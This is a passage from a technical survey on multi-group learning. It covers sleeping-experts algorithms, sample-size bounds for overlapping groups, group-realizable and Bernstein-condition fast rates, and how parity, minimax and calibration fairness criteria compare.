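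η · (regret against the pair) − η² · N(g) ≤ ln K.

Dividing by η gives

regret against the pair ≤ ln K / η + η · N(g).

The best choice of η is √(ln K / N(g)), which makes the bound 2√(N(g)·ln K). The bound holds for every benchmark, including the best one for the group.

The best learning rate depends on the group's size. With a million people, a million pairs and a group of 10,000 members, the best rate for that group limits its average regret per member to at most 7.4 percentage points. The best rate for the whole population is ten times smaller and raises the small group's bound to 38 points. But using the small group's rate for everyone raises the whole population's bound from 0.7 to 3.8 points.

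But each pair can have its own rate. If the learner follows each awake pair with probability proportional to the pair's weight times its rate, the total weight still stays constant, and the same proof shows that every group gets the bound for its own best rate.

### From regret to excess error

Online-to-batch conversion turns the regret bound, which applies to the training examples, into a multi-group guarantee for the population. It works because the weights before round t depend only on the first t − 1 examples, so example t is a fresh draw from the population.

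Let h\* be the best benchmark for g. In round t, the learner's loss minus that of h\*, counted only if the person is in g, has an expected value of

P(g) · (excess error on g of the weights before round t).

Added up over all n rounds, the actual differences are the regret on g. The expected values add up to n·P(g) times the excess error of the finished predictor Q, because Q averages the weightings. So the two totals differ only by chance. Sun and colleagues bound the difference with the Bernstein–Freedman inequality, which allows each round to depend on earlier ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every g in G,

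L(Q | g) − L(h\* | g) ≤ regret / (n·P(g)) + √( 2·ln(|G|/δ) / (n·P(g)) ) + ln(|G|/δ) / (n·P(g)).

Substituting the regret bound gives an excess error of order

√( ln(|G|·|H|/δ) / (n·P(g)) ),

in which the dependence on |G| is the best possible in general.

This argument uses a union bound over only the groups, with one comparison for each. Unlike the analysis of Prepend, it doesn't require counting the predictors that the method could have produced.

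The averaging is essential because the regret bound applies only to the total over all rounds. Any single set of weights could do badly on some group, even the final set, which reflects the most data.

With 1,000 groups, 1,000 benchmarks and ε = δ = 0.05, these formulas require about 57,000 members of each group, assuming that the learning rates fit the group sizes. This is close to the 56,000 that the tree needs for nested groups and far below the 50 million from Tosh and Hsu's looser constants.

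### Setting the learning rates without splitting the sample

The developer doesn't know the group sizes in advance. Counting members in the training sample would make the weights before round t depend on people who arrive later, and the conversion argument would fail. Tosh and Hsu therefore split the sample in half, count each group's members in one half to set the rates, and train on the other.

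Sun and colleagues use the whole sample for training by letting the rates change as it proceeds. Each pair's rate in a given round is roughly

√(ln K) / √(1 + number of group members so far),

with a numerator that grows very slowly. A pair for a rare group keeps a high rate for longer. The cost is an extra ln ln n next to ln K in the bound. For a million examples and a million pairs, that adds 2.6 to 13.8.

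They consider this a mild drawback compared with halving the sample. That is true of the order of the bound, but their proof also has larger constants. In the example with 1,000 groups and 1,000 benchmarks, it requires about 240,000 members of each group, while splitting the sample would require about 114,000 by the simpler calculation above. In practice neither may be necessary, because counting members doesn't require labels. A hospital with plenty of unlabelled records can use those to set the rates.

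### The price of near-optimal data use

The finished predictor's answers are random, and some of them still come from the early rounds, when the weights were nearly equal.

For probabilities under the squared loss, the randomness is easy to remove by returning the average prediction instead of a random one. The squared loss is convex, so averaging cannot increase the error on any group. For yes-or-no predictions, the obvious equivalent is to return the more likely answer, but this can double the error. If the random predictor errs on 20% of a group, the fixed one may err on up to 40%, which could be far above the best benchmark's error.

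Okoroafor gives a better method for yes-or-no predictions. It sorts the inputs, for example alphabetically, divides them into many small cells, and draws one fixed random number between 0 and 1 for each cell. The predictor answers 1 if the probability of predicting 1 for that input is at least the cell's number. Identical inputs then always get the same answer, and errors from individual cells largely cancel out across a group. The method treats very common inputs separately, because one unlucky number could affect a large share of the population. It uses a fresh sample to estimate which answer is better for those inputs. The extra data does not change the order of the sample size.

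Fixing the answers doesn't make them easier to explain, because a prediction can depend on thousands of weights from thousands of rounds.

The method also has to keep a weight for every pair. With a million pairs and a million examples, storing a set of weights for each example takes 10¹² numbers, unless the predictor recomputes them from the training data. The method can't be used when there are too many groups to list.

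### Data that arrive in sequence

The regret proof doesn't depend on where the examples come from, so it also applies to the online problem. Blum and Lykouris use AdaNormalHedge, a sleeping-experts algorithm that needs no learning rates. Its regret on every group is of order √(N(g)·ln K), where N(g) is now the number of group members who have arrived so far.

If someone proposes a new rule for a group during training, the learner adds it as an expert that has been asleep until then, and the other groups keep their guarantees.

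This assumes that the learner sees every outcome, but a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Blum and Lykouris therefore let the learner occasionally choose a person at random and learn the outcome. For a lender, that means approving the loan regardless of the prediction. Each such test counts as a loss of 1, the largest possible. They give three ways to schedule the tests, and the next table shows the regret of each on a group for n people and k groups, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor that all three share.

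| How the learner schedules tests | Regret on a group |
|---|---|
| Separately for each set of people in exactly the same groups | 2^(k/3) · N(g)^(2/3) |
| Once in every n^(1/3) people | n^(1/6) · N(g)^(1/2) |
| At a pace that adapts to the groups' sizes | k · N(g)^(3/4) |

Testing at a fixed interval is usually the best of these. For a group with 10,000 members in a million people, its regret is about 1,000, compared with 100 when the learner sees every outcome. Separate schedules have a smaller regret bound than the fixed interval only for groups smaller than n/4ᵏ, which is 1/64 of the population with three groups and one person in a million with ten. The adaptive pace has a smaller regret bound than the fixed interval only for groups smaller than n^(2/3)/k⁴, or about 120 people in a million with three groups.

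In the pay-for-feedback setting, no method can be expected to do better than N(g)^(2/3), even with disjoint groups. When Blum and Lykouris wrote, it was an open problem whether a learner could achieve that for overlapping groups without treating every membership pattern separately.

### Replacing the list of pairs with an optimization routine

Deng and colleagues designed online algorithms that call an optimization routine, or oracle, instead of listing every pair of a group and a benchmark. Given a set of weighted examples, the oracle returns the pair with the highest score on them. Ordinary ERM is the special case with only one group. Many of these optimization problems are hard in the worst case, but standard training methods often solve them well in practice.

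The algorithm is a game between the learner and an opponent that looks for neglected groups. Each round has three steps:

1. The opponent asks the oracle which pair would have gained most over the learner in past rounds. It adds random made-up examples to the data, so the answer varies from call to call.
2. It repeats this many times. The resulting collection of pairs takes the place of the weights on all K pairs.
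3. The learner chooses its probability of predicting 1 to minimize the collection's average advantage over it, whichever label turns out to be true.

No algorithm of this kind can work against a fully adversarial sequence. Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that, even with an oracle, driving average regret to zero takes running time that grows at least roughly as the square root of the number of experts. Deng and colleagues therefore restrict how the inputs arise. In the table below, d is an upper limit on the VC dimensions of the groups and the benchmarks, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

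| Assumption about the inputs | Regret on a group |
|---|---|
| Inputs and labels are independent draws from one unknown distribution | d^(1/3) · n^(2/3) + √(d·n) |
| An adversary chooses each input's distribution, within limits set by σ | √(d·n/σ) |
| All M possible inputs are known in advance | M^(1/4) · √N(g) |

In the second row, no input may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a known base distribution that the algorithm can sample from. The labels can be arbitrary. If σ is 1, every input comes from the base distribution, and if σ is 0.01, the bound is ten times as high as when σ is 1. The third row also allows arbitrary labels but requires finite classes.

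The first two bounds depend on the total number of people, not on the size of the group. With a million people, d = 10 and σ = 1, the second bound is about 3,200. Averaged per person, that is 0.3 percentage points for the whole population but 32 points for a group of 10,000.

The third bound does depend on group size, but this helps only if there are few possible inputs. If M is as large as n, the bound is below √n only for groups with fewer than √n members. For groups that small, both bounds exceed N(g), the largest possible regret.

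In 2026, Okoroafor improved on these results for inputs drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The labels can still be adversarial. The opponent adds noise to past examples instead of generating new ones, so it needs no samples from a base distribution. To predict, the learner randomly picks one of the opponent's pairs whose group contains the person, and uses that pair's benchmark. Whatever the label, the learner's expected loss equals the average loss of those pairs' benchmarks, so on average they do no better than the learner.

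The regret is of order √(d·n), up to logarithms, and the bound holds for all groups at once with high probability. The bounds of Deng and colleagues hold on average for each group separately, which is too weak for a guarantee on every group. With the stronger bound, online-to-batch conversion gives a predictor from about d/ε² training examples, compared with about d/ε³ under the earlier n^(2/3) rate. Here ε is the tolerance weighted by group mass. If ε instead limits the excess error within every group of mass γ or more, the method needs about d/(γ²·ε²) examples, which for small groups is more than listing every pair requires.

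It also needs a lot of computation, because training on n examples takes about n² calls to the oracle. With d = 20 and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is 8,000, which would mean 64 million calls before counting constants and logarithms.

The oracle may be hard to build. A developer may have one good routine for finding groups and another for finding benchmarks, but alternating between them can get stuck on a pair that neither routine can improve alone. Okoroafor proves that no efficient general method can combine the two routines into an exact joint one unless P = NP. The proof encodes the maximum-cut problem of dividing the points of a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the divide. In this construction, finding the best group or the best benchmark is easy, but finding the best pair would solve maximum cut.

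The joint oracle is unnecessary if nobody belongs to more than q groups and a program can list any person's groups. The groups' masses then add up to at most q, so at most q/γ groups can have a mass of γ or more. For example, five attributes with 1,000 values each, such as hospital, postcode and occupation, define about 10¹⁵ groups when any attribute can be left unspecified. But each person belongs to only 32 of them, so at most 3,200 groups can contain at least 1% of the population.

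Okoroafor's algorithm finds these larger groups in a sample, runs ERM once on each group's members, and combines the resulting rules with sleeping experts, using one expert per group. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* had proposed the same combination for the group-realizable setting. The algorithm needs about (d_H + ln(q/δ))/(γ·ε²) examples, where d_H is the VC dimension of the benchmark class. This number depends on γ and ε in the same way as in the original reduction, but the algorithm doesn't have to list every pair. It is still open whether separate routines for groups and benchmarks are enough to achieve the optimal rate in general.

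## When less data is enough

In the worst case, even the best possible method needs a sample that grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε takes four times as much data. But if the labels follow the benchmarks closely enough, the required sample grows only as about 1/ε, and halving the tolerance roughly doubles it.

The simplest such case is the group-realizable setting, where every group has an error-free benchmark, possibly a different one for each group. The learner can then reject a benchmark for a group after a single mistake. A benchmark whose error on the group is above ε gets through m members without a mistake with probability at most

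(1 − ε)^m ≤ exp(−ε·m).

By the union bound over all pairs of a group and a benchmark, every benchmark that survives on a group has an error of at most ε there, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the sample contains

m = ln(|G|·|H|/δ) / ε

members of each group. With 1,000 groups, 1,000 benchmarks and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 340 members of each, compared with 14,004 without the assumption. At a tolerance of 0.01, the figures are about 1,700 and 350,000. The saving is so large because one mistake is enough to tell an error rate of 5% from zero, whereas telling 35% from 30% means comparing two noisy averages.

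The assumption can save computation too. If some flat boundary separates the two labels perfectly, a computer can find one quickly, but if none does, finding the one with the fewest mistakes can be intractable.

However, the assumption is strong, because it must hold for every group in the family. Where two groups overlap, their error-free benchmarks must give the same answers. In the three-region example, this would force everyone in a, b and c to have the same label, because both benchmarks are constant and the two groups share region c. If the family includes the whole population, a single benchmark must be right about everybody.

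### Combining rules that disagree

Error-free benchmarks agree where groups overlap, but the rules a learner finds from a finite sample may not, so a plain majority vote among those rules can fail. A rule for women that errs on 1% of them may make all its mistakes in a subgroup containing 2% of women, and so be wrong on half of that subgroup. A few such rules could outvote the subgroup's own accurate rule.

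Tosh and Hsu's solution is to learn how much weight each rule's vote should have. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* describes the method in two steps:

1. Using the first half of the sample, find a benchmark for each group that makes no mistakes on the group's members.
2. Using the second half, run the sleeping-experts method with one expert per group and a learning rate of 1/2.

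Such a high learning rate works because the experts are almost always right. Suppose that in some round the learner errs with probability p. If group g's rule is right, its weight rises by a factor of 1 + p/2, which is at least 1.5^p. If the rule is wrong, its weight falls, but by no more than half. The total weight stays at |G|, so if the rule makes M mistakes,

1.5^(learner's expected mistakes on g) · (1/2)^M ≤ |G|.

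Taking logarithms shows that the learner's expected number of mistakes on g is at most about 2.5·ln|G| + 1.7·M. With 1,000 groups and a rule that makes no mistakes, this bound is about 17, however many members the group has. The average error on the group therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N(g), compared with 1/√N(g) in the agnostic setting.

For a benchmark class of VC dimension d_H, the total sample is of order

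( d_H·ln(1/(γ·ε)) + ln|G| + ln(1/δ) ) / (γ·ε).

The method is fast when the groups can be listed and an error-free benchmark is easy to find. A variant that follows the weighted majority gives every input a fixed answer. Prepend has a weaker guarantee because its sample bound grows as 1/ε² even in the group-realizable setting.

### Searching for one consistent labelling

The main proposal in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* does without voting. Call a labelling of all possible inputs "allowed" if, on each group, it matches some benchmark. The learner returns any allowed labelling that fits every training example. This is ERM over the allowed labellings, and it needs a sample of order

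( (d_H + d_G)·ln(1/(γ·ε)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (γ·ε).

Since the VC dimension d_G of the group family replaces ln|G|, the result also covers infinite families.

This is surprising because the class of allowed labellings can have infinite VC dimension, which normally makes ERM useless. For example, if every input is its own group and the benchmarks are "always 0" and "always 1", every labelling is allowed. With a million equally common inputs and a sample of 10,000 people, the learner might return a labelling that is wrong on 99% of the population.

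It still doesn't violate the guarantee, because each group contains only a millionth of the population, far below any reasonable minimum mass γ. An input that made up 1% of the population would almost certainly appear in the sample, and the labelling would get it right. The whole population is not a group in this family, so the guarantee doesn't limit the overall error.

The general proof uses the fact that an allowed labelling behaves like a single benchmark within each group. If the labelling fits the sample, the benchmark it matches on each group makes no mistakes on the sampled members of that group, so the calculation that gave 340 members applies directly. For infinite classes, it is enough to count the ways one group and one benchmark can divide the sample, rather than all the ways of combining benchmarks across groups.

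*The price of multi-group transductive learning* removes even the dependence on d_G. If d is the largest VC dimension that the allowed labellings have within any one group, then with high probability the error of this method, weighted by group mass, is at most of order

( d·ln²(n) + ln(1/δ) ) / n

on every group at once, for any family whatsoever. In the agnostic setting, by contrast, the data needed must grow with ln|G| for some families.

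But finding an allowed labelling is NP-hard. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* proves this by encoding a logic puzzle already known to be hard. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each containing three of the variables or their negations. A solution makes exactly one item in each clause true.

The encoding has one input for each variable and one "marker" input for each clause. Each clause's group contains its three variables and its marker. The clause's benchmarks are the labellings that make exactly one of its items true, label its marker 1 and label all other markers 0. The training data consist of the markers, all with label 1. On each group, the learner's labelling must therefore match a benchmark that solves that group's clause. Clauses that share a variable share an input, which can have only one label, so the labelling solves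 the whole puzzle.

In this construction, finding a benchmark that fits any given data is easy, and there are only as many groups as clauses. The difficulty comes entirely from making the groups' choices agree where the groups overlap. The weighted vote avoids this difficulty by letting the rules disagree, but it requires a list of groups. Finding a general method that uses only an optimization routine and needs no more data than ERM over the allowed labellings is still an open problem.

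### Choosing between two labellings

The bounds so far contain an extra logarithm, ln(1/(γ·ε)). *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* tries to remove it for a group fixed in advance, using an older idea from ordinary learning.

Suppose a learner knows the labels of all but one of n patients and must predict the missing label. In the one-inclusion graph, each point is a labelling of the n patients that the class allows, and a link joins any two labellings that differ on exactly one patient. If that patient's label is the missing one, the learner cannot tell the two labellings apart. A prediction strategy is a choice of one labelling from each linked pair.

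If five patients are sorted by age and everyone above an unknown cut-off has label 1, the six possible labellings form a chain from all 0s to all 1s. When one patient's label is hidden, the other four labels fit either one labelling or two neighbours in the chain. If the learner always chooses the neighbour with fewer 1s, it errs only when the hidden label belongs to the youngest patient with label 1. It therefore errs on at most one of the five patients, or one of n patients in general.

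Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that for any class of VC dimension d, some strategy errs on at most d of the n inputs. A new person is statistically like a member of the random sample, so the error after n examples, averaged over samples, is at most d/(n + 1), with no logarithmic factor. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2023) that some strategies with the best possible average error do not have the best possible high-probability bound.

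With several groups, a wrong choice on a link counts against every group that contains the patient. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* limits each group's wrong choices based on how dense the group's own links are, and uses a linear program to look for a strategy that meets all the limits. If such a strategy always existed, the expected error on any group fixed in advance, weighted by the group's mass, would be at most d/(n + 1), where d is the VC dimension of the benchmarks on that group.

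The proof that such a strategy exists has a gap, because it treats links that leave a set of labellings as if both ends were inside the set. A theorem in *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, published about ten weeks later, gives a graph for which no strategy stays within all the limits. The d/n bound could still be true, because the labellings in that graph have a high VC dimension on each group, but it now lacks a proof. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* gives a bound of order d·ln(n)/n for a group fixed in advance.

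The lower bound for all groups at once has a separate proof, based on the coupon collector's problem, and is unaffected. If the family has enough disjoint groups on which the benchmarks disagree, every learner needs at least

(d − 1)/(8·ε) + ln(1/(4·ε))/(4·ε)

examples to have a better than even chance of keeping every group's weighted error below ε, for some population. Here d is the largest VC dimension of the benchmarks on any one group.

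### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The graph that invalidated the proof also led to a separate result. In transductive learning, an adversary fixes n inputs and a labelling from a known class, one input is chosen at random, and the learner must predict its label from the labels of all the others. There is no underlying population. The "price" of multi-group learning is the factor by which the error on some group grows when the learner has to serve all groups instead of that one alone.

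If the groups are disjoint, the price is 1. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* proves that when groups overlap, the price can grow in proportion to the number of groups, up to about √n.

The construction has k groups and one input for each pair of groups. Each input belongs only to the two groups in its pair. With 45 groups, there are 990 inputs, and each group contains 44 of them. A group counts as "odd" if an odd number of its inputs have label 1, except for the last group, which counts as "odd" if an even number do. The allowed labellings are those with exactly one "odd" group.

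Suppose group i is the only odd group and the missing label belongs to the input shared by groups i and j. Changing this label makes i even and j odd, which is also allowed, so the learner cannot tell which of the two groups is odd. If the missing label belongs to an input outside group i, changing it would make three groups odd, which is not allowed, so the learner can work out the label.

A learner that needs low error only on group i can always guess that i is the odd one. It makes no mistakes in group i if that is right, and if the odd group is j, it errs only on the one input that i shares with j. But a learner that needs low error on every group must choose between i and j for each pair, and either choice is wrong if the other group is the odd one. For some labelling, it errs on average on at least 22 of the odd group's 44 inputs, compared with at most one for a learner that needs low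 error only on that group.

With a random sample, the penalty for learning every group at once is smaller, mainly because learning a single group becomes harder. In 990 random draws, about 37% of these inputs would never appear. Even a learner that only had to handle one group would have to guess their labels, for an error of about 18%, and guessing for every group at once would give about the same average error. For random samples in general, the penalty is between order ln(n) and order ln²(n), however many groups there are.

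The same paper gives methods that keep the transductive price below both k and 2√n, so the lower bound has the right order. The paper suggests that the price may also be high in online learning, where an adversary again controls the data, but no lower bound is known there.

### When the benchmarks are imperfect

Few real problems have error-free benchmarks. Sun and colleagues found a weaker condition that still brings the data requirement down to about 1/ε.

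Less data is enough when there is little noise in comparing the learner with the best benchmark for a group. Let W be the learner's loss on a person minus that benchmark's loss on the same person, so that the average of W over the group is the excess error. Detecting an average difference of ε takes about v/ε² people, where v is the variance of W. In the worst case, v stays large even when the excess error is small, which gives the usual 1/ε². But if v is at most B·ε for some constant B, the number falls to about B/ε.

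The group-wise Bernstein condition therefore requires that

average of W² on g ≤ B · (average of W on g)

for every predictor that the sleeping-experts method could produce, which means every weighting of the pairs of groups and benchmarks. In the group-realizable setting it holds with B = 1, because the benchmark's loss is always 0, so W is between 0 and 1 and W² is at most W.

To take advantage of the condition, Sun and colleagues use a sleeping-experts algorithm whose regret on a group is of order √(A·S) + A. Here S is the sum of W² over the group's members and A is about ln(|G|·|H|). If the total excess on the group is R, the condition makes S about B·R at most. Ignoring smaller terms, R is then at most √(A·B·R), and so at most A·B. This doesn't grow with the size of the group, and dividing by the number of members gives an excess error of order

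B·ln(|G|·|H|/δ) / (n·P(g)).

The developer doesn't need to know which groups satisfy the condition, because the same predictor gets the fast rate on those groups and the usual rate on the others. Tosh and Hsu had needed a separate algorithm for the group-realizable setting.

The fast bound's constants reduce its benefit at moderate tolerances. With 1,000 groups, 1,000 benchmarks, 95% confidence and B = 5, it requires at least 68,000 members of each group for a tolerance of 0.05, more than the 57,000 required by the ordinary sleeping-experts bound. For a tolerance of 0.01, it requires at least 340,000, compared with 1.4 million for the ordinary bound.

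Sun and colleagues give two more familiar assumptions that imply the condition.

The margin assumption applies to yes-or-no predictions under the zero-one loss. It requires that some benchmark makes the best possible prediction for every input in the group, and that the probability of label 1 is never within β of 1/2. Any other prediction then raises the expected loss on that input by at least 2β, so the condition holds with B = 1/(2β). If the likelier label always has a probability of at least 60%, B is 5, and if that minimum is only 51%, B is 50. Even with the 60% minimum, the best benchmark may still err on up to 40% of the group.

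The risk-gap assumption works for any loss. A group can be divided into membership patterns, which are sets of people who belong to exactly the same groups. The assumption is that in each of the group's patterns, every benchmark other than the group's best is worse than the best by at least Δ on average. Then B = 1/Δ. This is plausible for a few very different benchmarks but hard to satisfy for a rich class. For example, two decision trees may differ on one pattern and agree on another, where the gap between them is zero.

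In the original three-region example, the group {b, c} satisfies both assumptions with B = 4. The group {a, c} violates the condition, because the combined predictor beats the group's best benchmark and the average of W is negative. This violation does no harm, so the condition is sufficient for fast learning but not necessary.

### A clear best rule for each group is not enough

Checking the gap over each whole group is not enough, though it would be much easier than checking it in every membership pattern. A change to the three-region example shows why. Regions a and b stay as they were, but the probability of label 1 in region c is now either 50.5% or 49.5%, and the learner is not told which.

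Each group now has an obvious best benchmark. "Always 0" errs on about a third of {a, c} and "always 1" on about two thirds, and these rates are reversed on {b, c}. A learner that only had to do well on one of these groups could use a few dozen examples to pick the right benchmark.

A learner that serves both groups will quickly learn to predict 0 in a and 1 in b, but it must still choose a prediction for c. If label 1 is slightly more common there, "always 1" is the benchmark for {b, c}, and predicting 0 in c gives that group an excess error of 0.67 percentage points. If label 0 is slightly more common, predicting 1 in c gives {a, c} the same excess error.

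A sample of 10,000 people has about 5,000 from region c, and in 24% of such samples the majority label among them is wrong. Reducing that to 1% takes a sample of about 108,000. If the probabilities were half as far from 50%, the possible excess would be half as large, but the learner would need four times as many people to avoid it, which is the slow 1/ε² rate again.

The problem shows up in the Bernstein condition only if the condition covers combinations of benchmarks. Suppose label 1 is more common in c. On {b, c}, "always 0" differs from the best benchmark everywhere and has an excess of about 1/3, so the average of W² is only about three times the average of W. But a combined predictor that is right in b and wrong in c differs from the best benchmark on two thirds of the group and has an excess of 0.67 percentage points, so its ratio is 100. That ratio grows without limit as the labels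 in c approach a fair coin flip.

Sun and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They construct a set of populations in which every group has a positive gap between its best benchmark and the others, and each single benchmark satisfies the Bernstein condition with B = 6. For any learner and any sample size n, one of these populations gives a probability of at least 28% that some group has an excess error of at least

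1 / (14·√(n·P(g))).

If a group contains only a few inputs whose labels are close to a coin flip, the excess error can shrink at an intermediate rate, (n·P(g))^(−α) for some α between 1/2 and 1. The fewer such inputs there are, the closer α is to 1.

### What a developer can check

A developer can test group-realizability by running ERM on each group. If every benchmark makes at least one mistake on a group's members, the assumption fails. Zero mistakes in training are only weak evidence for it, because a rule from a flexible class may have memorized the labels. Fresh examples are more informative. If a rule makes no mistakes on 300 new members, its error on the group is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

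Less data can also be enough when a benchmark makes a few mistakes in the sample rather than none. With 1,000 groups, 1,000 benchmarks and 10,000 members of each group, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a benchmark's true error can exceed its sample error by at most 3.0 percentage points, whatever the sample error. The inequality behind the proof in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* lowers this limit to 0.7 points if the sample error is zero and 1.6 points if it is 1%, but gives a worse limit of 3.4 points if it is 10%.

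The margin is harder to check, because most inputs appear only once and a single label gives little information about a probability. If several experts label the same images, frequent disagreement suggests that many of the labels are close to coin flips. A developer can also fit a model that predicts probabilities and see how many of a group's members get values near 50%. But a group of people with a prediction of 75% might be a mixture of certain cases and coin flips that the model cannot distinguish. The margin assumption also requires that some benchmark make the best possible prediction throughout the group. This is easier to refute than to confirm, since it is false if a richer model clearly beats every benchmark on the group.

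To check the risk gap, the developer can compare each group's best benchmark with the other benchmarks separately in every membership pattern that has enough data. In the modified three-region example, this would show that the two benchmarks are almost tied in region c. The developer can't reliably check small patterns this way, because confirming a gap of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² examples from each pattern.

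A more direct check is to train on half the sample, then on all of it, and compare the excess errors on fresh data. Doubling the sample should roughly halve a group's excess error at the fast rate but reduce it by only about 29% at the slow one. The comparison is noisy when the excess is already small, so it is most useful for large groups. Without such evidence, it is safer to plan for a sample size of order 1/ε² and use the adaptive predictor, which achieves the fast rate on any group where the condition holds.

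## How equal error rates, worst-group error and calibration compare

The multi-group guarantee compares a predictor's error on each group with the lowest error that any benchmark achieves on that group. The equal error rates criterion compares the predictor's error between groups, and worst-group error is its error on the group where that error is highest.

Suppose one benchmark errs on 5% of group A and 20% of group B, and no benchmark does better on either group. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the criteria disagree about these three predictors:

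| Error on A | Error on B | Equal error rates | Worst-group error | Multi-group guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| 20% | 20% | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| 30% | 30% | Meets | Fails | Fails |

A developer could turn the first predictor into the second by making it wrong on another 15% of A. This helps nobody, but only the multi-group guarantee rules it out. The guarantee does allow B's error to be four times A's. Calibration, discussed last, concerns predicted probabilities rather than error rates.

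### Equal error rates and levelling down

Parity criteria require some rate to be the same in every group. The rate may be the error rate, the share of positive predictions ("demographic parity"), or recall, which is the share of actual positives that the predictor correctly identifies ("equal opportunity"). None of these criteria sets the level of the rate, so demographic parity holds whether the predictor approves everyone, no one, or 37% of each group.

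Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use an imaginary lung cancer screening system with lower recall for Black patients to show how equalizing error rates can do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and that the system catches 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. The developer first flags more Black patients, which raises the number caught to 70, and stops when further flags would cause too many false alarms. The developer can still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients, so that the system catches only 70 of them. Recall is then equal, but this last step leaves ten more white patients with a missed cancer and helps no Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down.

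This happens because developers usually pick the most accurate model among those that are equal enough across groups, and changing decisions on borderline cases adds the fewest errors. Flagging someone with a 48% risk adds only 0.04 expected errors, and so does no longer flagging someone with a 52% risk. Flagging someone with a 30% risk adds 0.4. The most accurate way to equalize recall is therefore to flag more borderline cases in one group and fewer in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof of this by Corbett-Davies and colleagues for well-calibrated classifiers.

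They also ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they enforced three parity criteria in turn on a standard census dataset, and each time the method raised the rate of the worse-off group and lowered that of the better-off group. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 did the same on German credit data. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision made recall more equal by lowering its average for every group. The gap between groups doesn't show whether each group's rate rose or fell, so developers should publish the rate for each group.

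Parity also requires sacrificing more accuracy as the group family grows. Rothblum and Yona warn that, with a rich family, trivial or deliberately worse predictions may be the only way to achieve it. In the three-region example, the best predictor is always right in regions a and b but errs on 3/8 of region c, so it already satisfies parity for {a, c} and {b, c}, with an error of 1/4 on each. But if each region is also a group, the predictor has to err on 3/8 of a and b too, which doubles its overall error from 3/16 to 3/8.

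The best argument for parity is that it needs no benchmark. Suppose B's error is 20% because a medical device gives less accurate readings for darker skin, as pulse oximeters did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Every benchmark that relies on those readings will be poor for B, so a predictor can satisfy the multi-group guarantee and leave the gap unchanged. A parity measure reveals the gap whichever H the developer chose. The right response is usually to get better measurements or more data for B, which no choice among existing models can provide. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity measures as a warning of such problems but object to using them to select models.

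The case for parity is stronger when groups compete for something scarce. Suppose an employer has 100 interview places and 100 qualified applicants from each of two groups, and a model invites 70 from one group and 30 from the other. Inviting 50 from each moves 20 places from the first group to the second, so it is not levelling down. The multi-group guarantee works poorly here because it compares the model with the best benchmark for each group separately, and either group's best benchmark would invite all 100 of its qualified applicants, using every place.

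If the concern is that too many cancers go undetected, setting a minimum recall for every group addresses it directly. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose such minimums to achieve "levelling up". In the screening example, a minimum recall of 70% would require higher recall for Black patients without requiring any reduction for white patients.

### Aiming for the lowest achievable maximum

A limit on every group's error raises the question of how low the limit can be. Minimax fairness sets it at the lowest maximum that any benchmark achieves:

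max{ L(f | g) : g in G } ≤ min over h in H of max{ L(h | g) : g in G } + ε.

The right-hand side is one number for all groups, and a single benchmark has to achieve it on all of them. In the multi-group guarantee, each group has its own target, the error of the benchmark that does best on that group. That benchmark does at least as well on the group as the minimax benchmark does, so a predictor that meets the multi-group guarantee also meets the minimax one.

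The reverse is false. In the three-region example, the lower of the two benchmarks' maximum group errors is 7/12, the error of "always 1" on {a, c}. "Always 1" therefore meets the minimax target, although its excess error on that group is 1/6. The predictor that combines the two benchmarks errs on only 1/4 of each group.

A single hard group can make the minimax target almost useless for the others. If the labels in one group are close to coin flips, its error will be near 50% whatever the learner does, and the learner can then meet the target with errors just as high on every other group.

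Still, the minimax target is always achievable, because some benchmark in H achieves it (or comes arbitrarily close, if H is infinite). The predictor also doesn't need to know which group a person belongs to. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, point out that the usual minimax formulation hides group membership at prediction time, whereas multi-group learning makes it available. A predictor that doesn't use group membership is useful where the law forbids applying different rules by race. The minimax formulation also allows the same input to have different typical labels in different groups, for instance when two hospitals diagnose by different standards.

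Researchers study this target under several names. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains neural networks for it, usually on a fixed dataset, by giving more weight to groups with high loss. Multi-distribution learning is the theoretical version, in which each group is a separate distribution and the learner can request examples from any of them.

*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) compared group DRO with a method that draws more examples from the hard groups instead of giving those groups more weight. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 41% with ordinary training, 42% with group DRO and 89% with the sampling method. Strong regularization, which keeps the network's weights small, raised group DRO to 87%. The sampling method did better in seven of the paper's eight comparisons. In the eighth, a language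 task with early stopping, it reached 43% and group DRO reached 78%.

### Requesting examples from each group

Let k be the number of groups and d the VC dimension of H. The obvious plan is to collect enough examples from each group to estimate every benchmark's error there, which takes about d·k/ε² examples in total. A learner that decides as it goes along where to sample next needs only about

(d + k) / ε²,

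ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = k = 50 and ε = 0.05, that is 40,000 examples instead of a million.

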